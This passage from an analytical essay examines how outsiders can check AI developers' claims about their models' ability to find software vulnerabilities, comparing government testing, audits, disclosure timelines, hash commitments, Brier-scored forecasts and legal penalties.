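A government institute can test a model that the public cannot use. Anthropic names UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and the research group METR among the outside organisations that have tested its models. UK AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI since 2023 and has made its tests harder as models improved, according to the institute's account, which OODA Loop reprinted. It can therefore compare a new model with older ones and with other developers' models on the same exercise. Using the institute's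 tests also removes the suspicion that the developer designed them to make its model look impressive.

UK AISI has no legal power to demand an unreleased model, so it tests what developers agree to provide. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually give outsiders deep access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that a developer can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

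Suppose developers submit ten models and the institute finds four of them dangerous. If developers that want to look powerful agree to publish only those four results, every published report will be accurate, but readers will conclude that every model the institute tests is dangerous. Developers that want to look safe could create the opposite impression by publishing only the other six.

An institute that relies on a developer's goodwill also has a reason to be tactful, and the model it tests may not be the one customers get. UK AISI, for example, apparently tested an early version of Mythos Preview in April. A developer could remove much of this doubt by announcing before the test which version the institute will receive and that the institute alone will decide what to publish. Silence afterwards would then be informative, whereas at present it could mean that nobody tested the model, that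 the test found nothing, or that the contract forbids publication.

### Auditors, and who pays them

An audit examines the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 that auditors should see training records, records of how managers made decisions and the inner workings of models, and should interview staff. Such access would address the problem in Milgrom's model, where a seller who knows many facts reports only the most favourable ones. An auditor who can see that a developer ran 40 tests and described five can report the results of the other 35.

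Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, which is the best anyone does today. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but they say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Even a good audit today could therefore miss a company's determined effort to deceive. They recommend the lowest level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

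In other industries, the audited company usually pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions, and the six security firms that Anthropic pays to check its findings have the same conflict. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. If all developers paid into one fund and a regulator chose each auditor, most of the conflict would disappear.

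Many of the paper's authors also have an interest in audits becoming normal. They work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which already test products or AI models and would probably get more work as a result.

Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary with the sensitive parts removed. This summary is useful to a hospital's head of security only if it states which version of the model the auditors examined and how much they had to accept without checking. It should also state the conditions under which the audit expires, because a change to the model can make an audit misleading within days.

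An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for months and can follow a model through training, instead of seeing it once at the end. She would probably notice if an announcement described a different version from the one outsiders had tested. But she may come to share the outlook of the people she works with, and the company still controls her access to its systems. Her contract should at least allow her to tell the public when the company refuses to show her something, even if she can't reveal what it was.

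California, where several leading developers are based, requires little of this by law. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report, for each new frontier model, the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. It does not require them to hire an auditor.

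### When the proof would help attackers

Stronger evidence of a software flaw is usually more useful to attackers too. In October, tools for attacking PHP appeared within hours after Calif's video leaked. Developers therefore have to release their evidence in stages, first to the maintainers who can fix the flaw, then to trusted checkers, and only later to everyone else.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* normally limits secrecy to 90 days for flaws that Anthropic reports before the end of 2026. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the limit will be 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity and 45 days otherwise, or the release of a patch if that is sooner. Anthropic will usually wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Garrity quotes a 45-day wait from the earlier policy.

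The new policy will let sceptics check Anthropic's claims sooner, but it will leave slow defenders more exposed. Verizon put the median time to fix a vulnerability at 43 days. An organisation that finishes 43 days after a patch is released would have been just in time under the old 45-day rule. Under the new 30-day rule, attackers will have the full details for almost two weeks before it finishes.

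Confidentiality agreements also limited what Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing could say until May 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic then allowed them to share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public. According to Tech Brew, an Anthropic spokeswoman said that the partners had asked for the agreements. That is plausible, since a bank would not want the public to read about security flaws in its systems. But because of the agreements, the lack of complaints from partners in the first weeks was poor evidence that they were satisfied.

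Schneier and David Lie argued in April that Anthropic could share far more data without making the model widely available. They also called for independent frameworks that countries would coordinate.

Hashes and trusted checkers would work better together. A public lottery could pick 100 entries from Anthropic's ledger, including withdrawn ones, and Anthropic could give those documents to UK AISI in confidence. The institute would check that each document matched its published hash, try to reproduce the flaw it described, and announce how many flaws were real and how many were serious. If 90 of the 100 were real, the share of real flaws in the whole ledger would probably be between about 84% and 96%. Attackers would learn nothing useful, and Anthropic could not choose which findings the institute saw.

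### Scoring dated forecasts

All these checks concern what a model can do or what a company did. A claim about what criminals will do can be tested only if the developer gives a probability and a deadline, and somebody later compares them with what happened.

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

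score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three people forecast the same three events, all with a deadline at the end of 2027. The events, forecasts and outcomes are invented.

| Event | Developer | Alarmist | Sceptic | Did it happen? |
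|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators document a gang that used AI agents for most of a break-in | 70% | 95% | 5% | Yes |
| AI agents run a botnet that defenders cannot remove for a month | 20% | 95% | 5% | No |
| Reported ransomware attacks on hospitals double | 40% | 95% | 5% | No |
| **Average Brier score** | **0.10** | **0.60** | **0.30** | |

The developer's three scores are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.16, which average about 0.10. The sceptic was on the right side of 50% twice but did worse than someone who said 50% each time, because the Brier score penalises confident mistakes heavily. Her 5% forecast for the event that happened carried a penalty of 0.90.

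A developer also gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes an attack has a 25% chance and says so, its expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.19. If it says 60% to attract attention, its expected score worsens to 0.25 × 0.4² + 0.75 × 0.6², or 0.31. But a developer that gains customers from alarm may accept a worse score, unless defenders check the scores before deciding whom to believe.

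Three forecasts are far too few to rank anyone. If the gang in the first row had not appeared, the sceptic's average would have been 0.0025 and the developer's 0.23. A developer can also improve its average by choosing easy questions, such as whether next year will bring more CVEs than this year. Someone else should therefore write the questions and put them to several developers and critics at once.

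Forecasts are harder to score when defenders take precautions, because the precautions may prevent the event that the developer forecast. A developer can partly allow for this by making the forecast conditional, such as a 40% chance of a serious attack if fewer than half of hospitals install a certain patch by June. If at least half install it, nobody scores the forecast.

AI developers have published very few warnings in this form. The clearest recent dated test came from a critic, Ottenheimer. Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days of its April announcement, and he fixed 6 July as the day to judge it. He gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him, but he wrote in advance that verified CVEs with reproduction steps would support Anthropic's claim and that a repetition of figures graded by its own model would count against it.

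### Penalties for false statements

The seller in Grossman's model tells the truth about his apples because he has to pay if he lies. Three kinds of American law could give AI developers a similar reason to tell the truth.

Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts when shares change hands, even in private sales. A stock-market listing brings more investors and stricter liability for the company's filings. Ottenheimer reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on 1 June 2026. If Anthropic had invented the 181 Firefox exploits, investors who bought shares because of that figure and lost money might be able to sue. The hospital could not use these rules to recover what it spent on emergency updates. Courts also tend to dismiss vague boasts on the grounds that no sensible investor would rely on them, so a warning of "severe consequences" carries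 little legal risk.

Consumer-protection law covers deceptive claims to customers. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing had found 53% accuracy. A developer that makes a false claim about how well its model finds vulnerabilities could face a similar case, especially if it charges extra for that ability. The law applies less clearly to a warning addressed to people who will never be customers, and the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement.

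SB 53 comes closest to covering warnings directly. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which in principle covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. It makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Without that exception, a cautious developer might stop warning people, because any forecast can turn out wrong.

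The law is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so it might not cover a false statement about the danger of ordinary break-ins at hospitals. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Ottenheimer puts Anthropic's valuation near $1 trillion, so a developer that large would probably fear the publicity and the investigation more than the fine.

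A court may also need years to rule on whether a statement was false, but the head of security has to decide this month. The threat of penalties helps her mainly by making developers more careful before they publish, and it works best for precise statements about tests. This gives her another reason to prefer a warning with figures.

The table compares the six devices on four doubts that a defender may have about a warning.

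| Device | Can the model really do it? | Did the developer show only its best results? | Did it change its claim afterwards? | Will people misuse the model, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible findings | Settled for the findings shown | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Hash commitments | Remains until someone opens and checks the document | Reduced, since withdrawals are visible | Settled from the day outsiders saw the hash | Remains |
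| Government tests | Largely settled for the version and conditions tested | Reduced if the institute decides what to publish | Remains | Remains |
| Audits | Reduced, but auditors still rely on the company's information | Largely settled if auditors see every test | Reduced if they see the original records | Remains |
| Dated forecasts | Remains | Reduced if someone else sets the questions | Settled if published in advance | Tested, but only at the deadline |
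| Legal penalties | Reduced for precise statements of fact | Reduced where an omission misleads | Remains | Remains, since honest forecasts can be wrong |
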